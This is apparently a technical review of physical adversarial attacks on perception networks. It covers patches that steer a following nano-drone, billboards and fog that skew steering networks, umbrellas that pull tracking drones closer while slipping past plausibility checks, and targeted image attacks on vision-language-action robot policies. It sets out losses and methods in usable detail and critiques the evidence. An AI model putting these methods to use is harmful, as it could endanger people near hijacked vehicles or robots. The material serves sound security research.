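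The largest version of the network makes 48 predictions a second. A Kalman filter blends each new prediction with earlier ones before the controller uses them. A single wrong prediction therefore has little effect, and an attacker has to influence many in a row.

A 30-degree error in the predicted yaw moves the point the drone heads for by 0.67 metres, even if p is exactly right. The network also estimates yaw less accurately than position. On test images, its average error is about 0.2 metres in distance, 0.2 metres sideways and 0.1 metres in height, but 28 degrees in yaw.

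### Pasting in a patch so that gradients can reach it

To optimise a patch, the attacker needs to know how the prediction would change if part of the patch were brighter or if the whole patch were further to the left. Hanfeld and colleagues simulate this by pasting the patch into stored camera images with a function they call place(C, P, T). Here C is the camera image, P is the grey-scale patch, and T is a matrix that sets the patch's size and position:

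T = [[s, 0, tₓ], [0, s, tᵧ], [0, 0, 1]].

The number s scales the patch, while tₓ and tᵧ shift it horizontally and vertically. The general form of the matrix also allows a rotation, but Hanfeld and colleagues left it out because a quadrotor tilts to move, so it can't hold a patch at an arbitrary tilt while staying in place.

The pasting step is differentiable, which means that a gradient can pass through it. Its design follows spatial transformer networks, which usually compute each pasted pixel as a weighted average of the nearest patch pixels. Suppose an image pixel falls between two patch pixels with brightness 0.2 and 0.8, a fraction u of the way from the darker one to the brighter one. Its brightness is

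0.2(1 − u) + 0.8u = 0.2 + 0.6u.

As the patch shifts, this brightness changes at a rate of 0.6 per patch pixel. Backpropagation gives the rate at which the loss changes with that image pixel, and the chain rule multiplies the two rates. Adding the products over all pasted pixels gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the shift. The gradient with respect to s is computed the same way.

The three numbers in T also correspond to a position in the room. A patch looks half as large from twice the distance, so s determines how far the attacker flies from the victim's camera, and tₓ and tᵧ determine how far it flies from the centre of the camera's view. In the flight study, s had to stay between 0.2 and 0.4, so the largest allowed distance was twice the smallest.

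A real drone can't hold its position perfectly, so the researchers added small random changes to T and random noise to the altered image during the optimisation. For the flight study, they also randomly distorted the patch's perspective to imitate the effect of airflow on it. This is a form of expectation over transformation, with the variation centred on the chosen positions.

### One patch, several target predictions

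For a single patch and a list of target predictions y*₁, y*₂ and so on, the attacker minimises

L = (1/N) Σ_C Σₖ ‖y*ₖ − f(place(C, P, Tₖ))‖,

where the sums run over N camera images and all the targets. The same patch P appears in every term, but each target has its own placement Tₖ. The attacker can thus switch from one prediction to another by flying to a different position, without changing what is printed on the patch.

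Averaging over the images makes the patch work wherever the real person stands. The single-patch study used the 4,028 test images published by Palossi and colleagues. For the flight study, the researchers added 2,116 images they had recorded in flight in their own laboratory. In both studies, they held back 10% of the images and measured the loss on those.

The comparison of methods used two targets, which put the person 1 metre ahead of the drone at the camera's height and either 1 metre to the left or 1 metre to the right. Neither target includes a yaw, so the yaw appears to have been free to take any value. With the controller of Palossi and colleagues, the attacker would then not fully control where the drone went, even if the predicted position matched the target exactly. But Hanfeld and colleagues wrote their own flight software because the original wasn't available, and theirs may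 use the yaw differently.

### Fixed, joint, split and hybrid optimisation

The gradient covers both the patch and its placements, so there is a choice about when to update each. Hanfeld and colleagues compared four methods:

- Fixed optimisation draws the placements at random once and then changes only the patch.
- Joint optimisation updates the patch and the placements together at every step.
- Split optimisation alternates between the two. It first improves the patch with the placements frozen. It then freezes the patch and tries 20 placements for each target, the current one and 19 random ones. Each gets a short round of gradient steps, and the best one stays.
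- Hybrid optimisation runs the joint method first and then searches for better placements as the split method does.

Like PGD's random restarts, the random placements help when gradient steps get stuck, for example because the best position for a patch is on the other side of the image.

Hybrid optimisation reached the lowest average loss in both studies, but its advantage over the joint method varied:

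| | Single-patch study | Flight study, two patches |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid loss compared with joint | 42% lower | 14% lower |
| Hybrid loss compared with split | 4% lower | 0.5% lower |
| Computing time of hybrid and split compared with joint | About 30 times | About 10 times |

The advantage may be smaller because, with two patches and two targets, each patch can specialise in one target, so its placement matters less. But the researchers also changed the images, the range of patch sizes and the random distortions between the studies, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. In the single-patch study, the restarts found better placements only during the first few rounds. Because the restarts required extra computation, Hanfeld and colleagues came to prefer the joint method.

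Fixed optimisation was the least effective method in both studies. Hanfeld and colleagues present it as the state of the art, modelled on an earlier attack that hid people from an object detector. But that attack kept choosing random placements throughout the optimisation, which makes a patch work in many positions. The fixed method chooses them only once, so it can't improve on an unlucky draw. The results support optimising the placement, but the earlier attack might have done better than this version of it.

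### Does the patch have to start as a face?

The search also needs an initial patch. The researchers first used a picture of a person from the images, on the assumption that a human figure would influence the network most. They then repeated the single-patch experiment with other starting patches, ten times each:

| Starting patch | Best method | Mean loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
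| Face 1 | Hybrid | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Face 2 | Split | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| Face 3 | Split | 0.040 | 0.032 |
| Random noise | Hybrid | 0.053 | 0.040 |
| White | Joint | 0.099 | 0.065 |

Hanfeld and colleagues conclude that starting from a face makes the attack more effective than starting from white or noise. The patch that started from white did clearly worse on average, but the one that started from the second face did no better than the one that started from noise. The choice of face apparently matters at least as much as using one. None of the finished patches looked like a person.

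If the losses are in metres, as the formula implies, a loss of 0.05 means the predicted positions were within about 5 centimetres of their targets on average. PULP-Frontnet's usual error for a real person is about 20 centimetres in both distance and sideways position. On stored images, a patch could therefore set the predicted position more precisely than the network can estimate a real person's. This is strong evidence that the patch controlled the prediction, at least for two targets and with the patch where the optimiser had put it.

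### Sharing several patches among the targets

The attacking drone can carry more than one patch and turn to show the one it needs. Hanfeld and colleagues assume at most four, one on each side of a box, partly to limit weight and partly so that the victim drone sees only one at a time.

The optimiser now also has to decide which patch serves which target. Picking the better patch outright at an early stage could lock in a poor choice, because both patches start out bad. The flight study uses a softmin instead, which gives every patch a weight that falls as its loss rises. For target k, patch m has the loss Lₘ and the weight

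wₘ = exp(−Lₘ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ).

Suppose two patches have losses of 0.1 and 0.9 for the same target. The exponentials are 0.905 and 0.407, which add up to 1.312, so the weights are about 0.69 and 0.31. The expected loss for the target is

0.69 × 0.1 + 0.31 × 0.9 = 0.35.

Minimising this expected loss favours the better patch more than the weights alone would, because the weights also change with the losses. If E is the expected loss, its derivative with respect to Lₘ is wₘ(1 + E − Lₘ), which is 0.86 for the better patch and 0.14 for the worse one. If a patch's loss exceeds 1 + E, the derivative is negative and the optimiser pushes that patch further from the target, so the patch can be used for other targets.

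The weights are closer together when both patches are good. Losses of 0.05 and 0.15 give weights of 0.52 and 0.48, although one patch is three times as far from the target as the other. The weights also depend on the units. In centimetres, the same losses would be 5 and 15, and the better patch would get almost all the weight.

After joint optimisation, each target gets the patch with the lowest loss. The split and hybrid methods instead draw a patch at random for each target, with softmin probabilities, so that they can try other combinations. They compute these probabilities from the same held-out images used for the reported test loss, so the test is not completely independent. The effect is probably small because there are so few combinations to choose from.

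### Why some targets were harder to reach

Hanfeld and colleagues increased the number of targets from one to ten to test how many the patches could serve. Nine targets put the person 1 metre ahead, with every combination of −1, 0 and 1 metre sideways and vertically. The tenth put the person 2 metres ahead in the centre.

The attack worked well for up to four targets. Beyond that, the loss and its variance increased. Using three patches instead of one lowered the loss per target considerably, while going from three to five made less difference. One attacking drone can carry three patches, so a single drone would be enough in most of these cases.

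The loss rose most clearly once the list included people more than half a metre above or below the camera. Hanfeld and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of such poses in PULP-Frontnet's training data, and the camera's geometry helps explain that scarcity. Palossi and colleagues give the camera's half field of view as 40.5 degrees. At a distance of 1 metre, a simple pinhole camera pointing straight ahead would therefore cover about 0.85 metres to each side, but only about 0.51 metres above and below its centre line.

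The network locates the person's head, as Motetti, Crupi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Adaptive Deep Learning for Efficient Visual Pose Estimation aboard Ultra-low-power Nano-drones*. By this geometry, eight of the ten targets put the head outside the image. Motetti and colleagues also compared a small network based on PULP-Frontnet with a larger one of a different design. Relative to the larger network, the small one did worst when the head was near an edge, especially in a corner. They didn't study attacks, but their results suggest that such networks are less reliable in the same region where the attacker had difficulty.

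Hanfeld and colleagues also found targets with a negative sideways offset more difficult because most people in the images stood on the positive side. The network's own training can't explain this difference in difficulty, since Palossi and colleagues mirrored training images at random to make left and right equally common. More likely, the patch has to counteract the effect of the real person in the image, which is harder when the person stands on the positive side and the target is on the negative side.

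### Where the attacking drone flies

The optimisation produces a list of target predictions, each with a patch and a placement. During the attack, a policy has to pick the most useful one. The flight study's policy works as follows:

1. For each target, calculate where the victim would fly if PULP-Frontnet output exactly that target.
2. Choose the target whose resulting position is closest to where the attacker wants the victim.
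3. Convert the placement for that target into a position relative to the victim, using the calibration of the victim's camera.
4. Fly there and turn so that the right patch faces the camera.

Suppose the controller follows the rule p + 1.3e, the predicted person faces straight back along the camera's line of sight, and the attacker has four targets at the camera's height. The attacker wants the victim to move 0.6 metres to the left:

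| Target prediction | Where the victim would fly | Distance from the desired position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m ahead, 1 m left | 0.3 m back, 1 m left | 0.50 m |
| 1 m ahead, centred | 0.3 m back | 0.67 m |
| 2 m ahead, centred | 0.7 m forward | 0.92 m |
| 1 m ahead, 1 m right | 0.3 m back, 1 m right | 1.63 m |

The policy chooses the first row, and the victim starts moving left. Once the victim has less than half a metre to go, the second row becomes the better choice, so the attacker stops pushing it sideways. With only these four targets, the policy would leave a gap of up to half a metre. More closely spaced targets would reduce the gap, but each patch would then have to produce a larger number of different predictions.

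Besides the network's parameters, the attacker needs the victim's current position and orientation, its camera calibration and the rule its controller follows. The policy assumes that the network's prediction matches every target exactly, so any remaining prediction error becomes an error in the victim's movement.

### Attacking the 8-bit network

The drone runs a quantised version of PULP-Frontnet, in which the weights are limited to 128 values and the intermediate results to 256. Rounding makes the network's output change in jumps, and the gradient between jumps is zero. To get useful gradients, Hanfeld and colleagues loaded the stored integer weights into an ordinary floating-point copy of the network.

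They then optimised single patches on either the full-precision network or this copy, and tested all of them on the copy. The table gives the mean test losses, with the spread in brackets:

| Method | Optimised on full precision | Optimised on quantised weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.401 (0.286) | 0.162 (0.066) |
| Joint | 0.052 (0.004) | 0.046 (0.024) |
| Split | 0.192 (0.138) | 0.048 (0.012) |
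| Hybrid | 0.053 (0.039) | 0.051 (0.015) |

Joint optimisation had the lowest loss in both columns, but on the quantised weights its loss was only 0.002 below the split method's and 0.005 below the hybrid method's, far less than the spread.

The differences between the columns are larger. Optimising the patch on the quantised weights instead of the full-precision ones reduced the loss by only 12% for the joint method, but by three quarters for the split method. Restarts alone can't explain the split method's poor transfer, because the hybrid method uses the same kind of restarts and its patches transferred well. An attacker who has only the full-precision parameters would do best to optimise the patch and its placement together for at least part of the search.

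The floating-point copy may not reproduce how the drone's chip rounds intermediate results. That rounding probably causes little error, since Palossi and colleagues found that the quantised and full-precision networks were about equally accurate on ordinary images.

### Three flights

For the flights, Hanfeld and colleagues prepared two patches for five targets and mounted them on opposite sides of the attacking drone. They wanted the victim to follow a smooth curve that moved it sideways within half a metre of the centre, at a constant height and a constant forward position. They measured the distance between the victim and this path under three conditions:

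| In the flight space with the victim | Mean distance from the path | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A human, no attacker | 0.57 m | 0.25 m |
| The attacker, no human | 0.47 m | 0.24 m |
| The attacker and a human | 0.34 m | 0.22 m |

The first row is a baseline with no attack. It confirms that the drone could follow a person, and it gives the drone's distance from the path when nobody is trying to steer it along that path. With the attacker alone, the distance was 0.10 metres (18%) shorter.

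The last row shows the best result, a 40% reduction, partly because of how the human happened to walk. Hanfeld and colleagues report that in the second half of this flight, the human distracted the victim from the attacker and brought it closer to the desired path, which lowered the error. The 0.34 metres therefore partly reflects a failure of the attack, and isn't evidence that the attack works better when a person is in view.

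The path never went more than half a metre from its centre, so a drone that just hovered there would also have had a small error. Its mean error would be 0.32 metres if the path was a sine wave, or 0.25 metres if the path went back and forth at a constant speed. Both are lower than the error in any of the three flights. A real drone wouldn't hover perfectly, but a mean error of 0.47 metres is still too large to show that the patches controlled the drone on a path this small.

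The mean error doesn't rule out control either. Hanfeld and colleagues attribute the large errors to drag on the patch, which kept the attacker from flying fast. If the victim had followed a sine-shaped path perfectly but a quarter of a cycle late, its mean error would have been 0.45 metres, close to the measured 0.47. The mean error therefore can't distinguish a victim that follows the path late from one that wanders. Comparing the intended and actual paths after correcting for the delay would help, as would using a larger path.

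The drone also strays from its intended position when it is not under attack. When Palossi and colleagues had people walk a set route with legs of 2.4 metres, the drone's median distance from that position was 0.41 metres. It was still 0.26 metres when perfect measurements from a motion-capture system replaced the network's estimates. Some of the error under attack is therefore probably due to the drone's normal lag, which no patch could remove. However, an error of 0.4 metres matters much less on a route with legs of 2.4 metres than on a path only 1 metre wide.

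The flights also don't show how much the optimised pattern contributed. In the single-patch study, the picture of a person shifted the predictions even before optimisation if it was in the right position, so a victim might follow a drone that carries an ordinary photograph of a person. None of the three conditions included such a flight, which would have separated the effect of a targeted attack from that of a decoy. A harder test would be to make the victim move left while the attacker flies to the right, since a decoy couldn't do that.

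### "Full control"

On stored images, the attack brought the network's predictions very close to a few chosen positions, but its control weakened as the number of targets grew, and the targets did not include yaw. Control was therefore less than full even on stored images, although the single-patch study describes the attack as giving "full control" over the network's predictions, and the flight study describes it as giving "full control" over the victim drone.

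The evidence for steering the drone itself is much weaker. The researchers tried to steer it only sideways, over a path 1 metre wide. The patch clearly distracted the victim drone from a person for part of a flight, but the measured errors don't show that the attacker could control the drone's position more precisely than the width of the path.

No independent group seems to have repeated the flights. The closest later work is *FlyTrap* (2025), a physical attack that pulls target-tracking drones closer instead of guiding them along a chosen path.

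Later research on PULP-Frontnet affects how far the flight results can be generalised. Cereda, Giusti and Palossi (2024), in *Training on the Fly*, flew the network in a difficult environment that it hadn't trained on, and it failed to follow the person. After the drone adjusted the network's parameters using 512 images from the new environment, it completed between 92% and 100% of the route. A drone can therefore leave its intended path in an unfamiliar room without any attack, so attack tests there would need unattacked flights in the same room for comparison. The adjustment also slightly changes the parameters that a white-box attacker relies on, and nobody has tested whether a patch made for the published network would still work on the adjusted one.

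## Does steering the prediction steer the vehicle?

Hanfeld and colleagues controlled a drone's predictions on stored images much more precisely than they controlled the drone in flight. Such a gap can arise because flight is a closed loop. Each prediction moves the drone, which changes the next camera image and therefore the next prediction. With stored images, a wrong prediction doesn't affect the images that follow.

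### A drone that corrects its own position

Suppose a drone follows a person and its controller keeps it directly in front of them. Its true sideways offset from the person is y, the network's estimate of that offset is ŷ, and the controller sets the sideways velocity to

dy/dt = −k·ŷ, with k = 0.5 per second.

Without an attack, ŷ equals y. A drone that is 1 metre off moves back at 0.5 metres per second and slows down as it gets closer, so the offset halves every 1.4 seconds.

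Now a patch adds 0.3 metres to every prediction, so ŷ = y + 0.3. The drone stops when ŷ is zero, which happens at y = −0.3. It settles 0.3 metres to one side of the person and stays there for as long as the patch works.

A different patch keeps the prediction at 1 metre wherever the drone is. The velocity is therefore always −0.5 metres per second, so the drone drifts sideways without settling. After 4 seconds it is 2 metres off. If the patch then leaves the camera's view while the person is still visible, the drone starts moving back.

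The patch that makes every prediction equal y* is a perfect targeted attack, but a constant y* lets the attacker choose only the drone's speed, not its position. To hold the drone in a particular place, the attacker needs the network to predict zero there and to predict values that send the drone back if it strays to either side. The target therefore has to change as the drone moves, which is why Hanfeld and colleagues switched between several targets in flight.

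The size of the error in each frame is a poor guide to any of this:

| Effect of the patch | Average error per frame | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.3 m to every prediction | 0.3 m | Settles 0.3 m off |
| Adds 1 m and subtracts 1 m in alternate frames, 48 times a second | 1 m | Shakes by about 1 cm |
| Pins the prediction at 1 m for 4 seconds | 2 m, rising from 1 m to 3 m | Ends up 2 m off, still moving |

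The alternating error is more than three times as large as the constant one, but it moves the drone only about a thirtieth as far. The pinned prediction also looks different on recorded images. If the recorded drone stayed in front of the person, the error would be 1 metre in every frame, the same size as the alternating error.

### Steering angles and early mistakes

A steering error accumulates twice, first into a change in the car's direction and then into sideways movement. If a car at 40 km/h turns by 30 degrees per second at full steering, and its rate of turning is proportional to the steering input, an error of 5% of full steering turns it by 1.5 degrees per second. If nothing corrects the error, the car moves about 0.9 metres sideways in 2.5 seconds.

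If the same error lasts only half a second, its effect depends on when it occurs. An error at the start of the 2.5 seconds moves the car about 33 centimetres by the end, while one in the last half-second moves it less than 4 centimetres, even though the average error per frame is the same.

*DeepBillboard* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) attacks networks that predict a steering angle from a dashboard camera's image. It optimises a picture on a roadside billboard to maximise the sum of the steering errors over all the frames in which a passing car films the billboard. An attacker can push the predicted angle left or right by choosing the sign of the gradient, but can't specify an angle.

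Across seven recorded road scenes, the highest average error for one network in one scene was 41.93 degrees. The most resistant of the four networks had average errors between 0.44 and 25.01 degrees. Zhou and colleagues attribute its resistance partly to training on images cropped to the road, which reduced the roadside's influence. In most scenes, the error grew as the billboard filled more of the image, so the largest errors tended to come just before the car passed the billboard, when they had the least time to affect the car's position.

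For the physical test, Zhou and colleagues put a billboard beside a campus road, drove past it at 20 miles per hour, and ran the networks on the video afterwards. The average steering-angle error ranged from 4.86 to 26.44 degrees, which shows that a real billboard can produce large errors in changing light and from changing distances. A person was driving, though, so the errors did not affect the car's path. The researchers had no self-driving car and tried to compensate by including videos of abnormal driving in the optimisation.

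They did propose a way to convert an angle into a distance. A car with speed v that follows a wrong angle α′ instead of the correct angle α for a time i would leave its track by

v · i · sin(α′ − α).

For a car travelling at 40 miles per hour with a steering error of 16.24 degrees, the formula gives a sideways deviation of 1 metre after 0.2 seconds. It assumes that the car immediately travels in the direction of the error, whereas a real car has to turn first. It also leaves out any correction in the next frame, which Zhou and colleagues give as a reason to attack many frames together.

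### Fog with a minimum deviation

Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, changed the weather instead of a billboard. They trained a second network to turn photographs of sunny roads into foggy ones and added a term to its loss that rewards a change in the predicted steering angle:

θ − ‖N(φ(x)) − N(x)‖.

Here N is the steering network, φ(x) is the foggy version of image x, and θ is the minimum deviation, usually 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees). A deviation to either side counts, as in the attack on DroNet by Tian and colleagues, so this attack is untargeted.

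As printed, the formula doesn't enforce the minimum, because θ is a constant and drops out of the gradient. The loss keeps rewarding larger deviations after the prediction has moved by θ. Machiraju and Balasubramanian report that changing θ affected the images and the training time, which the formula alone can't explain.

Ordinary fog might also disturb a steering network, so the researchers compared fog generated with and without the extra term. The predicted angles differed by an average of 1.09 radians for one steering network and 0.76 for another, so the extra term had a large effect of its own. Retraining the two networks on the generated fog reduced the deviation from 1.81 to 0.17 radians and from 1.88 to 0.2, but the researchers didn't train a new fog generator against the retrained networks. All the tests used single images, and none involved driving a car.

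### Optimising the billboard while the car drives

When the car acts on the network's predictions, a billboard optimised on recorded video becomes less effective the further it pushes the car off the recorded path, because the camera's images look less like those in the recording. *DeepManeuver* (von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum, 2023) addressed this by putting a driving simulator inside the optimisation.

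The simulated car approaches the billboard one step at a time. At each step, the method calculates a steering angle that would bring the car closer to the desired manoeuvre and uses PGD to adjust the billboard toward it. The simulator then moves the car, which produces a new image, and the process repeats. The loss has two parts:

L₁(N(imageₙ + η), targetₙ) + Σ L₂(N(imageₜ + η), ψₜ).

The perturbation η is the pattern on the billboard. The first part pulls the network's current output toward the target angle. The second part keeps the output for each earlier image close to ψₜ, the angle the car actually steered to at that time. Without it, a change to the billboard that helps now could undo an earlier turn, and the car would never have reached its current position. Using ψₜ instead of the network's raw output also accounts for the limit on how far the car's wheels can turn between two frames.

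Running the car off the road needed no precise angle, so for that goal the loss pushed the steering as far as possible to one side. The researchers compared their method with their own reimplementation of the method of Zhou and colleagues, whose published code didn't run. For each combination of road, direction and billboard resolution, they made 50 billboards with each method and drove past each billboard ten times. The table gives the share of runs in which the car crashed or left the road, for billboards of 10 by 10 coloured squares:

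| Road and intended turn | Optimised on recorded images | Optimised while driving |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, left | 0.0% | 30.4% |
| Straight, right | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Right-hand curve, left | 8.8% | 10.8% |
| Right-hand curve, right | 15.0% | 94.2% |
| Left-hand curve, left | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Left-hand curve, right | 8.2% | 31.2% |

Optimising while driving raised the success rate by an average of 20.7 percentage points across all three resolutions. But with the highest-resolution billboards on the right-hand curve, it forced the car off to the left in only 3.4% of runs, compared with 17.6% for the older method.

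The direction of the turn often mattered more than the method. Right turns were easier on every road, probably because the training track had five right-hand curves and only one left-hand curve.

The first row also shows that the average steering error can be misleading. On a scale where full steering is 1, the billboards optimised on recorded images shifted the steering 0.013 to the left on average, as intended, but never got the car off the road. Those optimised while driving shifted it 0.017 to the right on average, the wrong way, but succeeded in 30.4% of runs. In the other runs, the car drifted slightly to the right, which outweighed the successful runs in the average. Von Stein and colleagues also point out that small errors can add up over time, and that one large error at the right moment can be enough.

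Including earlier frames in the optimisation raised the success rate. For a left turn on the straight road, 5.4% of runs succeeded when the optimisation began 20 metres from the billboard, and 31.4% when it began at 28 metres. Adding random noise to the images during optimisation also helped, since no two runs take exactly the same path. In a similar test that began at 24 metres, the success rate was 3.4% without noise and 45.4% with the best amount.

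### Driving through chosen points

von Stein and colleagues then tried manoeuvres in which the car had to pass through particular places. For these they used the squared distance to a target angle and recalculated the angle at every step. This is a targeted attack in the strict sense, with a y* that changes as the car moves. Of the steering attacks described here, it comes closest to controlling a vehicle's path.

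They made 25 billboards for each manoeuvre and drove past each one ten times. A run succeeded if the car's centre came within 1 metre of every chosen point:

- The car hit the billboard itself in nearly all runs. It followed the road normally for most of the way and turned only near the end, so the test runs closely resembled the optimisation run.
- It changed lanes in slightly more than half of the runs. With a tolerance of 2 metres the figure was over 85%, but that is a loose test for a manoeuvre in which the car was only 1.21 metres from its original path on average.
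- It cut the inside of a corner in 68.4% of runs. In three others, the car went straight on where the road curved.

These results are evidence of control, but they come entirely from simulation, and the billboards were tested on the same roads used to optimise them. The steering network is a copy of an older design, trained on just enough images to drive one track reliably. Von Stein and colleagues expect all the methods to do worse against a better network. The optimisation also takes longer, 405 seconds per billboard compared with 53 when it begins at 28 metres.

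A fixed picture has to produce the right steering angle at every point of the approach, which limits how complicated the manoeuvre can be. A display that tracks the car could show a different picture for each position. Patel and colleagues had proposed such a billboard, but von Stein and colleagues found that the paper gave too little detail to reproduce it.

*UniAda* (2026) presents a universal, multi-objective attack on end-to-end driving systems, which turn camera images into driving commands such as steering.

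### Visual odometry and errors that stay

The drone that follows a person can recover from an attack because it measures its offset from that person again in every frame. A drone that relies on visual odometry instead gets its position by adding up its estimated movements, so an error caused by the patch remains in the total after the patch is out of view.

Suppose a drone flies 45 metres in a straight line while its camera takes 270 frames. If every estimate of the drone's rotation between frames is wrong by 0.1 degrees in the same direction, by the end the estimated heading is off by 27 degrees and the estimated position by about 10 metres. If errors of the same size alternate between left and right, the estimated position is off by only about 4 centimetres.

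*Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems* (Nemcovsky, Jacoby et al., 2022) therefore uses a loss that accumulates the movements estimated by TartanVO, the visual odometry network it attacks. The loss multiplies these movements together as 4 × 4 matrices and measures the distance between the resulting position and the true one. To make the search smoother, it also adds up this distance for shorter parts of the flight. The attack maximises the loss, so it is untargeted.

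The simulated patch is a 30-metre square on the side of a building and fills about 22% of the image on average. Nemcovsky and colleagues optimised it on flights of about 10 metres, then used it in a closed loop on ten flights of 45 metres, where a navigation program steered toward a destination using the network's position estimates. The patch still made the drone deviate from its correct path.

To get real images, the researchers flew a small drone indoors and recorded its true movements with motion capture. They marked out an area on a screen and inserted the patch there in the recorded frames, adjusting its brightness to the lighting. The patch again increased the error, but it was added after the flight, so it could not affect how the drone flew. TartanVO also received the true length of each movement, which in practice a drone would have to estimate, for example from its speed.

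Nemcovsky and colleagues suggest that their adversarial attack may be the first on a closed-loop control system, although Wiyatno and Xu had already tested posters on a drone that followed people. A patch that steers odometry to a chosen position would need a different loss, which minimises the distance between the estimated final position and the target. The accumulated position from Nemcovsky and colleagues could be used in this loss with little change.

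In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori attack odometry that tracks distinctive points in the image. Their patch shows content that moves steadily in one direction, and in simulation it causes serious errors in the estimated position. They too report deviation, but not toward a chosen destination.

### Pulling a drone closer

The attack in *FlyTrap* uses a drone's feedback control to draw it closer. Many camera drones follow a person by keeping the person's bounding box at a constant size. If the box shrinks, the controller flies the drone closer, as it would if the person had moved away. The tracked person holds up an umbrella with an adversarial pattern, which makes the tracker predict a small box inside the umbrella.

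The loss measures the distance between the predicted box and a chosen one, so the attack on the tracker is targeted. A short calculation gives the distance at which the drone should stop. Suppose it begins at distance d₀ from a person of size s_h, who opens an umbrella of size s_u. The attack makes the box r times as long as the umbrella appears in the image. Apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, so the box regains its original size when

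r · s_u / d = s_h / d₀, which gives d = r · (s_u / s_h) · d₀.

If the umbrella is 0.6 times as large as the person and r is 0.5, a drone that starts at 10 metres stops at 3 metres. Like the drone with the constant 0.3-metre error, it settles and goes no further. To pull the drone all the way in, the pattern has to make r smaller as the drone approaches.

*FlyTrap* defines r as a ratio of areas but uses it as a ratio of lengths in the calculation. A box with half the umbrella's area is 0.71 times as long, not half as long, so by the area definition the drone in the example would stop at 4.2 metres.

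The researchers made r fall during the approach by optimising the pattern on images that simulate the drone's view from several distances. This progressive pattern reveals finer detail as the drone gets closer, and the tracker's box keeps shrinking relative to the umbrella. With an ordinary pattern, the tracker locks onto one part of the umbrella and r hardly changes.

They tested six umbrellas on four trackers whose parameters they knew, from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. Every umbrella brought the drone within 9 metres, the assumed range of a net gun, in every test. Only the two progressive umbrellas ever brought it within half a metre, and they did so every time.

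The 100% rate needs some qualification because some of the starting distances were already within 9 metres, so those tests would have met that threshold without an attack. The half-metre result is more convincing, but a person carried the drone forward until the box returned to its original size. This tests the feedback between distance and box size but leaves out the drone's momentum, its delays and the way it tilts when it accelerates.

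In tests on recorded video, the progressive patterns met the criteria for a successful attack 53.6% of the time, averaged over a range of thresholds. The rate was 36.0% when the umbrella was printed with a photograph of the tracked person instead. This suggests that much of the effect needs no optimisation when the photograph matches the person and the place. In a new location the gap was wider, with 61.8% for the patterns and 27.3% for the photographs.

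### Staying plausible to other checks

A system that checks whether the tracker's output is plausible might flag a box that suddenly shrinks or changes shape. *FlyTrap* therefore adds a consistency constraint to the targets. The box should have the proportions of a person, shrink gradually, and agree with the outputs of other networks, such as a pose estimator.

PercepGuard, a defence that checks the shape and movement of the box, raised an alarm for 60.7% of the unconstrained attacks and 2.8% of the constrained ones. VOGUES, which also compares the tracker with an object detector and a pose estimator, raised one for 88.8% of the unconstrained attacks and 52.4% of the constrained ones. But an ordinary umbrella set VOGUES off 66.3% of the time, more often than the constrained attacks did. The researchers had to rebuild part of VOGUES, so the original might perform differently.

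In most cases, the constraint lowered the attack's success rate only slightly. Against the tracker MixFormer, the success rate on recorded video was 78.7% without a constraint, 76.8% with the constraint for PercepGuard, and 69.4% with the one for VOGUES.

### Commercial drones

The researchers didn't know the parameters of the commercial drones, so these tests were black-box. Unlike the white-box tests, they used drones in actual flight, with ten flights for each model:

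| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | – | – | 80% |

The researchers also recorded the DJI Mini 4 Pro's controller screen. The box shrank to a small part of the umbrella as the drone approached, which supports the explanation that the smaller box caused the movement.

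Only one of the umbrellas worked on these drones, and it didn't use the progressive design. Its pattern, optimised against MixFormer, contains a shape that resembles a small standing person. The shape may work partly as a decoy, fooling many trackers because it looks like what they are meant to follow. None of the flights tested an umbrella with an ordinary picture of a person, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from the resemblance and how much from the optimisation.

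The attacker could choose the direction of the drone's movement, but none of the physical tests checked whether an umbrella could hold a drone at a chosen distance, such as 5 metres. The formula can be used to choose r for that purpose, but the researchers set the target for r to zero when they optimised the printed patterns, to make the box as small as possible. They then counted how often the drone came within a given range.

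## Can the same method dictate the actions of a robot arm?

A robot arm typically needs seven numbers at every step, and it has to reach for an object, grasp it and carry it, in that order. An attacker who wants to dictate the arm's actions must therefore control more outputs than on a drone, and must do so over many steps, while every movement changes the next camera image.

Most of the policies researchers have attacked are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the carrot", into motor actions. The attacker alters the images but not the instruction.

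### How a VLA outputs an action

OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model, outputs seven values at each step: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its rotation, and one for whether it is open or closed. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model divides the range of each movement into 256 equal bins and predicts a bin instead of a number. OpenVLA is therefore formally a classifier, and an attacker who wants bin t can minimise the cross-entropy, −log pₜ, as in a targeted attack on any other classifier.

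Unlike most labels, though, the bins have an order, and cross-entropy does not depend on it. Suppose the attacker wants no sideways movement, and a patch gives the zero bin a probability of 40%. The cross-entropy is 0.92 wherever the other 60% falls. If that 60% is on the neighbouring bin, the output is wrong by about 0.007, which hardly matters. If it is on the last bin, the arm moves sideways as far as it can in one step.

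A distance separates the two cases. Averaging the bin values vᵦ, weighted by their probabilities pᵦ, gives what Wang and colleagues call a soft action, and the attacker can minimise

(Σᵦ pᵦvᵦ − y*)².

With values from −1 to 1, this loss is about 0.00002 in the harmless case and 0.36 in the other. The loss can also be misleading. If −1 and 1 are equally probable, their average is 0, but the arm would move at full speed in one direction or the other.

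Other VLAs produce actions differently. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, attacked several kinds and give a loss for each. With OpenVLA added, the main types are:

| How the VLA produces actions | Examples | Loss for a targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a bin for each value | OpenVLA | −log pₜ for the target bin |
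| Outputs a sequence of tokens that encodes several steps | FAST | Average −log p of the target tokens, each given the target tokens before it |
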